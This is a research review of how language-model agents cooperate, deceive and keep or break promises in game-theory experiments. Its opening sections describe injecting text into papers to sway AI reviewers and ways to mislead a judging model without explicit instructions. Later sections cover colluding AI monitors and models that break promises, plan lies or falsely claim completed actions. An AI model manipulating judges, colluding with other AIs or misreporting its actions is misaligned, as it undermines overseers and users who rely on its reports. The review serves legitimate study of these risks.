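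Experiments with language models that review scientific papers suggest that a strategy's text could manipulate the model judging it. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers inserted text into papers to sway the models reviewing them. The text strongly influenced every reviewing system they tested. One system detected the manipulation in 8 of 50 cases, partly because it also received an image of each page, in which the inserted text was invisible.

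In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested how often nine frontier models changed their verdicts when challenged. The models did so 25% to 71% of the time after simple, scripted pushback, and 62% to 91% of the time when another model tried to persuade them. The changes usually made the verdicts less accurate. A strategy document can't dispute a verdict, so these figures don't transfer directly to Glass's game. But they show that judges can change their verdicts easily under pressure, which Glass's comparison of three judges did not test.

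Models are getting better at ignoring injected instructions. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. A newer judge would probably reject a document that simply ordered it to share.

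The judge might still be misled by a document that contained no instructions to it. Anti-exploiter's test, for example, is whether the recipient intends to share with more than its own copies, and whether someone could describe it as kind, cooperative or generous. An author could fill a document with friendly intentions and then add a condition for sharing that hardly anyone meets. The document would not break a rule against injection, and a judge might reasonably conclude that it passes.

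The payoffs limit how much such a document could gain. Suppose it always takes when it is the dictator, but Mirrors mistake it for a sharer with probability f. It then averages 4.11 + 3.43f, while Mirrors average 6.87 with each other, so it does better than they do only if f is above 0.80. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and readers who always recognised each other, the threshold would be 0.50. Glass's tournament is therefore a fairly easy test of whether cooperation can survive deception, and none of its nine documents used deception.

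### A judge with nothing at stake

The judge earns no points, so it has no reason to prefer TAKE. It interprets a rule rather than choosing an action for itself. Glass suggests that the reasoning that leads models to defect against an opponent whose policy they can't read might lead them to cooperate conditionally when they can read it. The tournament doesn't test this. A model told to earn as many points as possible might correctly predict that its opponent would share and still choose TAKE.

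The game also guarantees that players do what their documents imply. The judge's output is the player's move, so a document works as a commitment, much like a submitted program. If a model published the document and then chose its own move, the text would be closer to cheap talk unless something forced the model to follow it.

Glass acknowledges that its game is limited to single encounters with only two options and to strategies that are "legible with certainty", and that misrepresented strategies would change how the game works. Outside the game, people could not rely on an AI system's own description of its strategy. They would have to test its behaviour and study its internal workings, and the system might be trying to look good in those tests.

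## When an agent knows only part of the counterpart's policy

Glass's judge read every strategy in full, but agents in ordinary use can rarely do that. Companies often keep their models' weights and prompts private, so an agent may know only that its counterpart runs on the same model, or that the two gave similar answers in some test. In theory, even a single number can be enough information for cooperation, if a player can't switch to defection without changing it.

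### Cooperation based on one number

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied agents that observe only how different their policies are. As in an open-source game, each player submits a policy that chooses an action in the base game. The policy receives a number that measures how much it differs from the opponent's policy.

In the worked example, the base game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each policy is defined by a single threshold θ and cooperates if the number it receives is at most θ. That number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise, which differs for each player and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

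If both players choose θ = 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most 1/2. Both policies now receive a number that is higher by d, so the opponent defects with probability d. The deviator defects with probability 2d, because its own threshold has also fallen by d. Under these payoffs, a player always gains 1 point by defecting and loses 3 if the opponent defects. The deviator's average payoff is therefore

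3 + 2d − 3d = 3 − d,

which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. Larger deviations do even worse.

The result depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a small deviation would gain about 4d and lose about 3d, so mutual cooperation would not be an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation would become an equilibrium if the number rose by at least twice the gap between the thresholds, because the opponent would then react more strongly to a deviation.

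Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1, which leads to partial cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's: for any outcome that gives each player more than their threat point, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 if the players submit two particular policies and 1 otherwise, so it works much like CliqueBot.

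More natural similarity measures rule out unequal bargains in symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. The measure must treat both players alike, give copies the highest similarity, and allow a player to look as different as possible whatever it plays. The best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

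Learning to cooperate in this way is harder. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are both complicated functions that a network has to learn. The payoff was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When randomly initialised networks took turns improving their replies to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these pairs, 26 then settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than half of the possible gain over mutual defection. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the preparatory training, but they unlearned part of it when they trained against each other.

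### Telling language models how similar their counterpart is

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told language models how similar another agent's decision-making was to their own. Each model received the rules of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an instruction to maximise its own points. The researchers then gave it a percentage, such as 70%, for how similarly the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, and said that the other agent had the same information and was also maximising its own points. The model replied with a probability for each action. The researchers collected ten replies from each of nine models at every similarity level from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points.

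In Oesterheld and colleagues' game, a player who submits a less cooperative policy lowers the similarity score, and the opponent reacts to the lower score. Ordinary self-interest is therefore enough to prevent this deviation. In the language-model experiment, the score is fixed before the model chooses, so defecting can't lower it. A purely self-interested model has a reason to cooperate only if it treats its own choice as evidence of what the other agent will choose. Evidential decision theory allows this because it judges an action partly by what the action indicates. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends defection however similar the agents are.

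Suppose an evidential reasoner takes the score s as the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, and expects the other agent to defect otherwise. Cooperating earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so the reasoner should cooperate if s is above 50%.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, then a sharp rise to full cooperation, reached between 60% and 80% |
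| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | The same end points, with a more gradual rise |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, full cooperation by 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% cooperation when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score, with cooperation rising slowly |

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The similarity scores therefore had a large effect on six of the nine models. In examples of their reasoning, models drew opposite conclusions from the same information. At 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued that both players would notice that defection dominates, so both would defect. Other models argued that two identical reasoners would make the same choice, and that mutual cooperation was the better of the two possible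 results.

Kundu and colleagues repeated the test on five of the models with other payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays 5 points instead of 2, and defecting against a cooperator pays 6, the predicted switching point falls to 20%. If those payoffs are 10 and 11, it falls to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma switched earlier, with cooperation close to 100% once the score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 should not move the switching point, and it made no qualitative difference. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched abruptly at about 50%, as the calculation predicts.

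Some models responded differently to equivalent wordings. When the researchers replaced "70% similar" with "30% different", Gemini's behavior hardly changed, but Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude defected throughout. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some cases when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

A three-player public goods game was harder for the models. Each player could keep one point or put it into a pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting when the other players' scores reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that when each of the other players has a score of 50%, both copy a contribution only a quarter of the time. However, a player's payoff in this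 game depends on the expected number of other contributors, so the switching point in their theory is still 50%, and the models were more cautious than the theory predicts.

The researchers tested mostly smaller or cheaper models, at low reasoning effort. More capable models may respond to such scores more often, since Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation which found that capability correlated with more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

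### What the similarity was measured on

A similarity score is useful only if it predicts how the other agent will act in the game. To test whether models consider this, Kundu and colleagues named a benchmark as the source of each score. The ten sources included decision-theory problems, moral dilemmas, expert-level exam questions, a questionnaire about career interests, and coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent. The researchers set the scores themselves and asked the models to think hard about how much the benchmark mattered.

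The source of the similarity score mattered surprisingly little. Cooperation rates were about the same for most sources as when the researchers named none, except that with a named source, Claude now cooperated more as the score rose. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that measured similarity between random sequences. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores, but at 100% similarity DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

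The random sequences were a flawed control, though, because the prompt still included the claim that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own. A model that trusted this claim had a reason to respond to the score. The result shows that many models don't question a poorly supported claim of similarity, which is worrying, but they may have been reacting to that claim rather than to the coin tosses.

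In a further test, Kundu and colleagues used real similarity scores. Five models answered 150 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the researchers measured how often each pair agreed. They also had each model rate its similarity to another model after reading that model's answers and explanations, but not its own. They then gave the models these scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the average payoffs, where 1 corresponds to mutual defection and 2 to mutual cooperation.

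| Source of the score | Measured agreement | Models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Decision-theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Higher payoffs don't show that the scores were accurate. Two models that answered the moral dilemmas at random would agree about 49% of the time, and some of the dilemmas are easy, such as whether a surgeon should follow procedure or make a critical mistake. High agreement on such questions is weak evidence of how the models will play the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the exam questions, models agreed so rarely that the scores led to almost no cooperation, but the models' own ratings were high enough to restore most of the cooperation.

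GPT-5.4 mini illustrates the danger. It defected at every score, yet all the measured scores outside the exam questions were between 62% and 99%. A model that cooperated with it because of such a score would get nothing.

### Models told that they are playing themselves

An agent might also know only which model its counterpart runs on. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) studied this case with a repeated public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the total contribution by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points while the pair gained 0.6.

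Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick play Qwen3 235B. In one condition, they told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent". In the other, they falsely told it that its opponent was the same model as itself. They also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it no such instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions.

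The table shows how much the average contribution per round changed when models believed they were playing themselves, in cases where both players had the same instruction. The first number in each cell comes from the original prompts, which named the opponent again every round and asked for reasoning. The second comes from a repetition with reworded prompts that did neither.

| Model | Collective | Neutral | Selfish |
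|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 / −0.5 | +0.5 / +0.3 | +3.0 / +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 / −0.3 | +0.5 / +0.2 | +3.3 / +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 / +0.4 | +0.2 / −0.2 | +2.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 / −0.1 | +0.1 / −0.4 | +2.6 / −0.6 |

With the original prompts, models given the collective instruction gave less to a supposed copy of themselves, while models given the selfish instruction gave more. The largest change was a rise of 4.2 points, by a selfish Qwen3 playing against a collective Llama 4. Long and Teplica suggest that collective models may have become wary of defection, but this is a guess, because the models seldom commented on playing themselves.

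The table shows that, in the repetition, the large increase under the selfish instruction almost disappeared for two models and became a decrease for the other two. This seems a bigger change than the authors convey when they describe the differences as slightly less pronounced. Across both versions, only five or six of the nine combinations of instructions produced statistically significant differences.

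The original prompts may have caused some of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the repeated reminders as a hint, and in one game it counted seven of them "with increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". The experiment also never named a different model as the opponent, so it can't separate the effect of facing oneself from the effect of facing any named opponent.

Long and Teplica then had four real copies of each model play together with the same instruction, in 50 games per condition. This time, models given the collective instruction tended to give more when they knew that the others were copies. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more, while Qwen3 gave more only in the first five rounds. Under the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 gave less, and Claude showed no significant difference. None of GPT-4o's differences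 were significant. Knowing that the opponent is a copy seems to affect some models, but these results don't support a general prediction about whether models will give more or less.

### Evidence about the other agent, or favour towards one's own kind

A model might cooperate with a similar agent because it takes its own choice as evidence of the other's, or because it cares more about agents like itself. The difference matters because a model that favours similar agents might help a copy even when the copy has no choice to make, or when the model gets nothing in return.

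Favouritism and the evidential explanation predict exactly the same shift in the switching point, so the shift doesn't support one over the other. Suppose a model values each of the other agent's points at s times one of its own, where s is the similarity score. In the standard version of Kundu and colleagues' game, a model that cooperates gives up 1 point and the other agent gains 2. The model therefore cooperates if 2s > 1, or s > 50%. In the versions with higher payoffs, the model still gives up 1 point but the other agent gains 5 or 10, so the switching points are 20% and 10%. This inequality is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict when animals help their relatives.

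The two explanations differ in how well they fit results from other games. In the Stag Hunt, two players earn 5 points each if both hunt a stag, while a player who hunts a hare earns 3 regardless. Mutual stag hunting is already an equilibrium, and most models hunted the stag when nobody mentioned similarity. They hunted it less often at low similarity scores. An evidential or predictive reading explains this easily, since a dissimilar partner might choose differently. Favouritism explains it less well, because models that defected in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma showed little goodwill that a low score could reduce.

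The result in Chicken was similar. At a score of 0%, Gemma always drove straight, and Gemini swerved only 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for most models without a score. The stated reasoning was that a completely different opponent would make the opposite choice and swerve. This reasoning uses the score to predict the opponent's move, but the prediction is dubious.

The models' written reasoning also supports the evidential explanation. Kundu and colleagues had another model label the reasons the models gave. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason throughout. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. However, none of the 17 labels covered favouring similar agents, so the labelling could easily have missed that motive.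 Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what causes a model's choice.

Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) tested this more directly in a workshop paper that Kundu and colleagues cite. They told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on whether the models expected the other player to reason the same way, rather than on whether both players were the same model.

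Long and Teplica's results fit neither explanation well, because models gave less to a supposed copy under the collective instruction. A model that favoured its own kind should have given more to a copy under every instruction. An evidential reasoner should have done the same, since two players who both contribute everything earn 16 points per round, compared with 10 if neither contributes. The game was repeated, so models could also have been trying to influence later rounds.

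The evidence better supports the evidential explanation for the models that responded to similarity scores, but it doesn't rule out some favouritism. A one-way dictator game like Glass's could separate the two. The recipient in that game makes no choice, so the dictator's choice can't be evidence of what the recipient will do. If models still shared more with similar recipients, favouritism would be the more likely reason.

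### When nobody can see a deviation

A company could train its agent to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing its answers to moral dilemmas. The agent's similarity score would stay the same, so other agents would continue to cooperate with it.

Duclaux and colleagues study this problem with a model of partial transparency. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but several programs may produce the same one. Under full transparency, the belief puts all the probability on the actual program, while under no transparency it is the same whichever program the opponent submits.

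A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action in the base game, there must be another program that takes that action on that belief and gives the opponent the same belief as the original program did. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the base game. The theorem applies to equilibria in which players randomise neither their programs nor their actions.

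The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma is short. Suppose that Alice and Bob submit programs that form an equilibrium, and that Alice's program cooperates.

1. Alice has another program that looks the same to Bob's program and defects on the belief that her current program receives.
2. If she submits it, Bob's program receives the same belief as before and takes the same action.
3. Bob's program has not changed, so Alice's new program receives the expected belief and defects.
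4. Alice's payoff rises from 3 to 5 if Bob's program cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if it defects.

Alice gains in both cases, so the original programs were not in equilibrium. The same argument applies to Bob. Mutual defection is the only outcome left, and it remains an equilibrium, as it does under full transparency.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation can't be sustained in equilibrium if one player can deviate undetectably, even if the other player's policy is securely known. If Alice can deviate this way, her program must defect in equilibrium. Bob would then get 0 by cooperating, but he could always get at least 1 by submitting a program that defects unconditionally.

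The theorem doesn't imply that cooperation is possible whenever some deviations are detectable. It also doesn't cover players who choose their programs at random, because a player would then face several possible beliefs, and the definition doesn't guarantee a single program that defects on all of them while looking the same to the opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues mention black-box testing, where one player sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. The other player can then change the program's behaviour on all other inputs without being noticed. Tests can therefore deter defection only if the program can't distinguish them from a real interaction. Whether anyone could detect such changes in a neural network is a separate question.

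### How much transparency formal programs need

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much cooperation their library of eight programs could sustain at different levels of transparency. They adapted each program to act on a belief about which opponent it faces. The adapted program works out what it would do against each possible opponent, and cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, where α is the program's caution. Even FairBot can be exploited under this rule if its belief is misleading.

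They created the beliefs in two ways. Behavioural signals gave more probability to programs that acted like the actual opponent, and syntactic signals gave more to programs with similar source code. They defined the level of transparency t as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes:

t = 1 − H(B|S) / log₂ 8.

Here, log₂ 8 = 3 bits is the uncertainty about which of the eight programs the opponent is, and H(B|S) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the signal. At t = 0.48, for example, the signal removes 1.44 of the 3 bits.

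Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria at transparency levels from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. They then ran replicator dynamics from random starting mixes, as they had under full transparency. The table shows the lowest level of transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
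| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection. At t = 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at all levels, but no population ended there once full cooperation was also an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycled and mutual cooperation occurred about 20% of the time.

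These thresholds depend on the open problem about proof length mentioned earlier. The table assumes that the relevant proofs are too long for the programs to find. If the programs can find them, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cautious programs can also have cooperative equilibria at low transparency. Above that level there is a range in which full cooperation is impossible, so more transparency would not always help.

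The players could also choose from only eight programs, all with the same caution. A larger library might contain a defector that looks like a cooperator, which would raise the thresholds or remove the cooperative equilibrium.

All of these results concern small formal programs. Language models helped write the proofs, but none played the game. Duclaux and colleagues write only that they expect to see the effect in frontier language models. They regard it as a possible danger because, in their application, the agents are AI systems that are supposed to check each other, and mutual cooperation represents collusion.

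Kundu and colleagues' experiment also produced sharp switches to cooperation, but it doesn't confirm this prediction, because transparency and similarity are different measures. A transparency level of 0.7 means that a signal removes 70% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent is, whereas a similarity score of 70% is a claim about how alike two agents are. In most of the experiments that used similarity scores, the researchers made up the scores.

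## What models do with promises that nothing enforces

An agent that cannot inspect its counterpart can still ask about the counterpart's plans. If nothing makes the counterpart keep its word, the answer is cheap talk, a useful comparison for readable code and enforced contracts. Breaking a promise is an undetectable deviation, so in theory promises should make no difference in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In games with several equilibria, they could still help players settle on one.

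### Promises assigned to the models

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six one-shot games with three to five players.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The dish is worth 5 or 10 and costs 2 or 8, but the group splits the bill equally |
| Public goods | Contribute 0–5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the total contributed |
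| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0–5 fish | The player's own catch, or nothing if the total exceeds three fish per player |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0; others get 1 if somebody volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | Staying pays 0; going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise |
| Weakest Link | Effort of 0–5 | Three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice the player's own |

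The researchers wrote the promises into the prompts instead of having the models make them. They gave each model the rules, what it had "publicly announced", and what the other players had announced. They told it to maximise its own payout and asked for its actual action with brief reasoning. No one acted as the other players, whose announcements were only text in the prompt. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

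On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest (29.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash the most (68.2%). Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by comparing each result with what would have happened if everybody had kept their promises. The last column of the table gives the paper's results averaged over all models and group sizes.

| Type | Own payoff | Group | How often models took the opportunity | Share of all broken promises |
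|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% | about 52% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% | about 28% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% | about 5% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% | about 15% |

Models were about twice as likely to take a profitable opportunity to break a promise when doing so did not hurt the group as when it did. This partly reflects the choice of games, because every profitable break hurts the group in the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game, while none counts as harmful in the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol. GPT-5 took every profitable opportunity in the first two games.

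The "win-win" label is also accurate only if everybody else keeps their word. Suppose all five players have announced that they will volunteer. If one drops out and the other four still volunteer, that player gains a point and nobody else loses any. If all five drop out for this reason, each loses 5 points.

### Breaking a promise or ignoring it

Some models may have ignored their announcements. Every possible announcement came up equally often in the scenarios, so a model that ignored its own would break 1/2 of its promises by chance in the three games with two options and 5/6 in the three games with six. The average across the six games would be 66.7%. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its promises in groups of three, four and five alike.

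The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and about half the time the reasoning did not mention the announcement. This share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes stated its reasons openly, writing in one case that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

These ratings are a rough guide. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have considered its promise without writing about it. In one of the paper's examples, the model argues in its reasoning for keeping its promise but breaks it.

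### Promises that models choose to make

A model might take a promise more seriously if it made the promise itself. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same six games, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five played for 10 rounds. In each round, the players privately wrote down their plans, announced their actions one after another, then chose what to do. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated the 10-round game 20 times in each condition.

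The table covers groups of five copies of one model. The first number is the share of announcements the model broke. The number in brackets is the share of those breaks it had planned in private.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
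| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

When models broke nearly all their promises, they had almost always planned to. Most of GPT-5.2's broken promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma were instead late changes of plan. The prompts may have inflated the share of planned breaks, because they asked separately what the model intended to do and what it would say in public, then repeated the private plan when asking for the final choice. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

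A model could also break its promise by cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, a Prisoner's Dilemma for five players, the expensive dish always earns a player 3.8 points more, but everyone gets 2 points if all order it and 3 if all order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, earning 2.00 points per round. Llama had no obvious reason to misstate its plans, but it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 points per round.

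Some models became more honest with experience but no more cooperative. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second, but it kept ordering the expensive dish. In the public goods game, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke fell from 97% to 5%, but it was contributing almost nothing by the end. Claude also became more honest in that game, and its contributions rose from nothing to about 2 of its 5 tokens.

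Claude's results in Weakest Link fit the theory best. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so a player who expects the others to choose 5 does best by choosing 5. Claude announced and chose 5 every time, earning the maximum of 5 points per round. GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.62 in the same game, so the chance to talk was not enough by itself. The experiment had no condition without announcements, and Claude might have chosen 5 anyway.

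### Groups of different models

The researchers also placed one or two copies of one model in a group with another. The table gives average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when a single outsider announced first.

| Group | Outsider | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama among four GPT-5.2s | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama among four Claudes | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 among four Llamas | 4.15 | 2.60 |
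| Claude among four Llamas | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude, either way round | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues think Llama loses because it acts as if announcements were binding and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as not binding.

The paper's figures do not support this explanation well. The payoffs imply that the GPTs and Claudes ordered the expensive dish almost every time, while Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds among GPTs and 52% among Claudes. Yet the GPTs had falsely announced the cheap dish 79% of the time, and the Claudes only 14%. Llama was more generous to the group that usually admitted what it would order. When Llama announced last, it ordered the cheap dish in just over half the rounds in both groups, although the GPTs again made far more false promises.

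A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish whatever the others announce. It did so in the all-Llama groups, where everyone kept announcing the expensive one. The losses also depended on the group's make-up. In groups of two Llamas and three GPTs, the Llamas earned 2.85 points more than the GPTs, a reversal that the paper doesn't discuss.

### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

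*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that the speaker can't carry out, even if they are sincere. It looks at chatbots and their users instead of players in a game. A typical case is a chatbot that promises to remind the user tomorrow, although it runs only when the user writes to it.

In one experiment, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters received 293 requests for reminders, later messages and similar services. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their replies failed. In 37.2% of replies, the model promised something it had no way of doing, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have already done something it had not done. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a failure rate of only 4.4%, mostly because it said what it could not do.

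GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. It labelled more replies as failures than human judges did, but Tang and colleagues calculate that the smaller models' true failure rate was at least 31.5%. About half the requests came from templates written for the study, and models failed more often on those than on requests from real sources.

Giving the smaller models a scheduling tool cut their failure rate to 14.8%. In some of the remaining failures, the model promised a reminder but never scheduled it. Telling the models when they would run and what they would remember lowered the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had the scheduler. Having the models rewrite replies that the judge flagged worked better, cutting failures by 42.5 percentage points without tools and 12.5 with the scheduler.

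A listener can predict this kind of failure from which tools the speaker has and whether it will be running when the promise is due, without knowing the speaker's intentions.

### Telling a model that its counterpart has made a commitment

A prompt can also assure a model that its counterpart will cooperate. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such assurances with 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each based on a two-player game. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision. A model reads each story from both sides in turn and recommends an action for each, and the researchers combine the two recommendations.

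Six models also received versions with an extra paragraph. In one version, the other party had sent a private message saying it intended to take the cooperative action. In another, it had signed "a binding legal agreement with significant penalties" that committed it to that action.

Without any addition, 62% of the combined choices produced the highest total payoff. The contract raised this to 65%, the smallest gain among the five additions Cobben and colleagues tried. Telling the model that a respected mediator had privately recommended the cooperative action raised it the most, to 93%.

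The contract's small effect makes sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which was the most common game in the benchmark. A self-interested player still does better by defecting against a counterpart bound to cooperate unconditionally, just as it would against CooperateBot.

In Chicken, both assurances backfired. Both players drove straight in 6% of cases without an assurance, 26% with the message and 38% with the contract. Driving straight is the best reply to a driver who will swerve, and because both players' prompts contained the same assurance, each could count on the other to swerve.

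Real contracts would have made both drivers swerve, so there would have been no crashes. The experiment therefore tests whether models believe a commitment described in a prompt, not how they behave under one. The rise in crashes suggests that they often believed it, and that they found the contract more convincing than the message. The models were also advising a character in a story, so they might act differently when playing for themselves.

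### When an announcement helps the listener

A stated intention can be honest and still not be useful. Its usefulness depends on the game, the speaker and the listener. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements when it played with copies of itself, 66% when one of the other four players was a Claude that announced first, and 21% when it played with four Claudes and announced first. In all three settings it ordered the expensive dish almost every time, which a listener could have predicted from the payoffs alone.

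In Weakest Link, players cannot tell from the payoffs which effort level the others will choose. Claude kept every announcement it made to copies of itself, so an announcement from Claude would help a new partner predict its choice.

A speaker that breaks nearly all its promises can still be useful to a listener who has noticed the pattern. In El Farol, Llama kept announcing that it would go to the bar and then stayed home. A Claude that announced first among four Llamas averaged 7.40 points per round. It must therefore have gone to the bar about three-quarters of the time, even though the Llamas' announcements implied that the bar would be full. GPT-5.2 averaged only 1.30 in the same position.

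## Mediators and payment contracts proposed by the models

Contracts and mediators can support cooperation where promises fail, but someone has to design ones that work. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the models design them. They also had the same models play the same games with other aids to cooperation, such as repeated rounds.

### Six models and four dilemmas

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. The table gives each player's payoff when all defect and when all cooperate.

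| Game | Choice | All defect | All cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 1 | 2 |
| Public goods, three players | Keep one point or put it in a pool that grows by half and pays out equally | 1 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Name a number from 2 to 5; equal numbers pay that amount, otherwise the lower player gets the lower number plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2 | 2 | 5 |
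| Trust Game | Player 1 may invest more money with player 2, who may share the returns | 4 | 10 |

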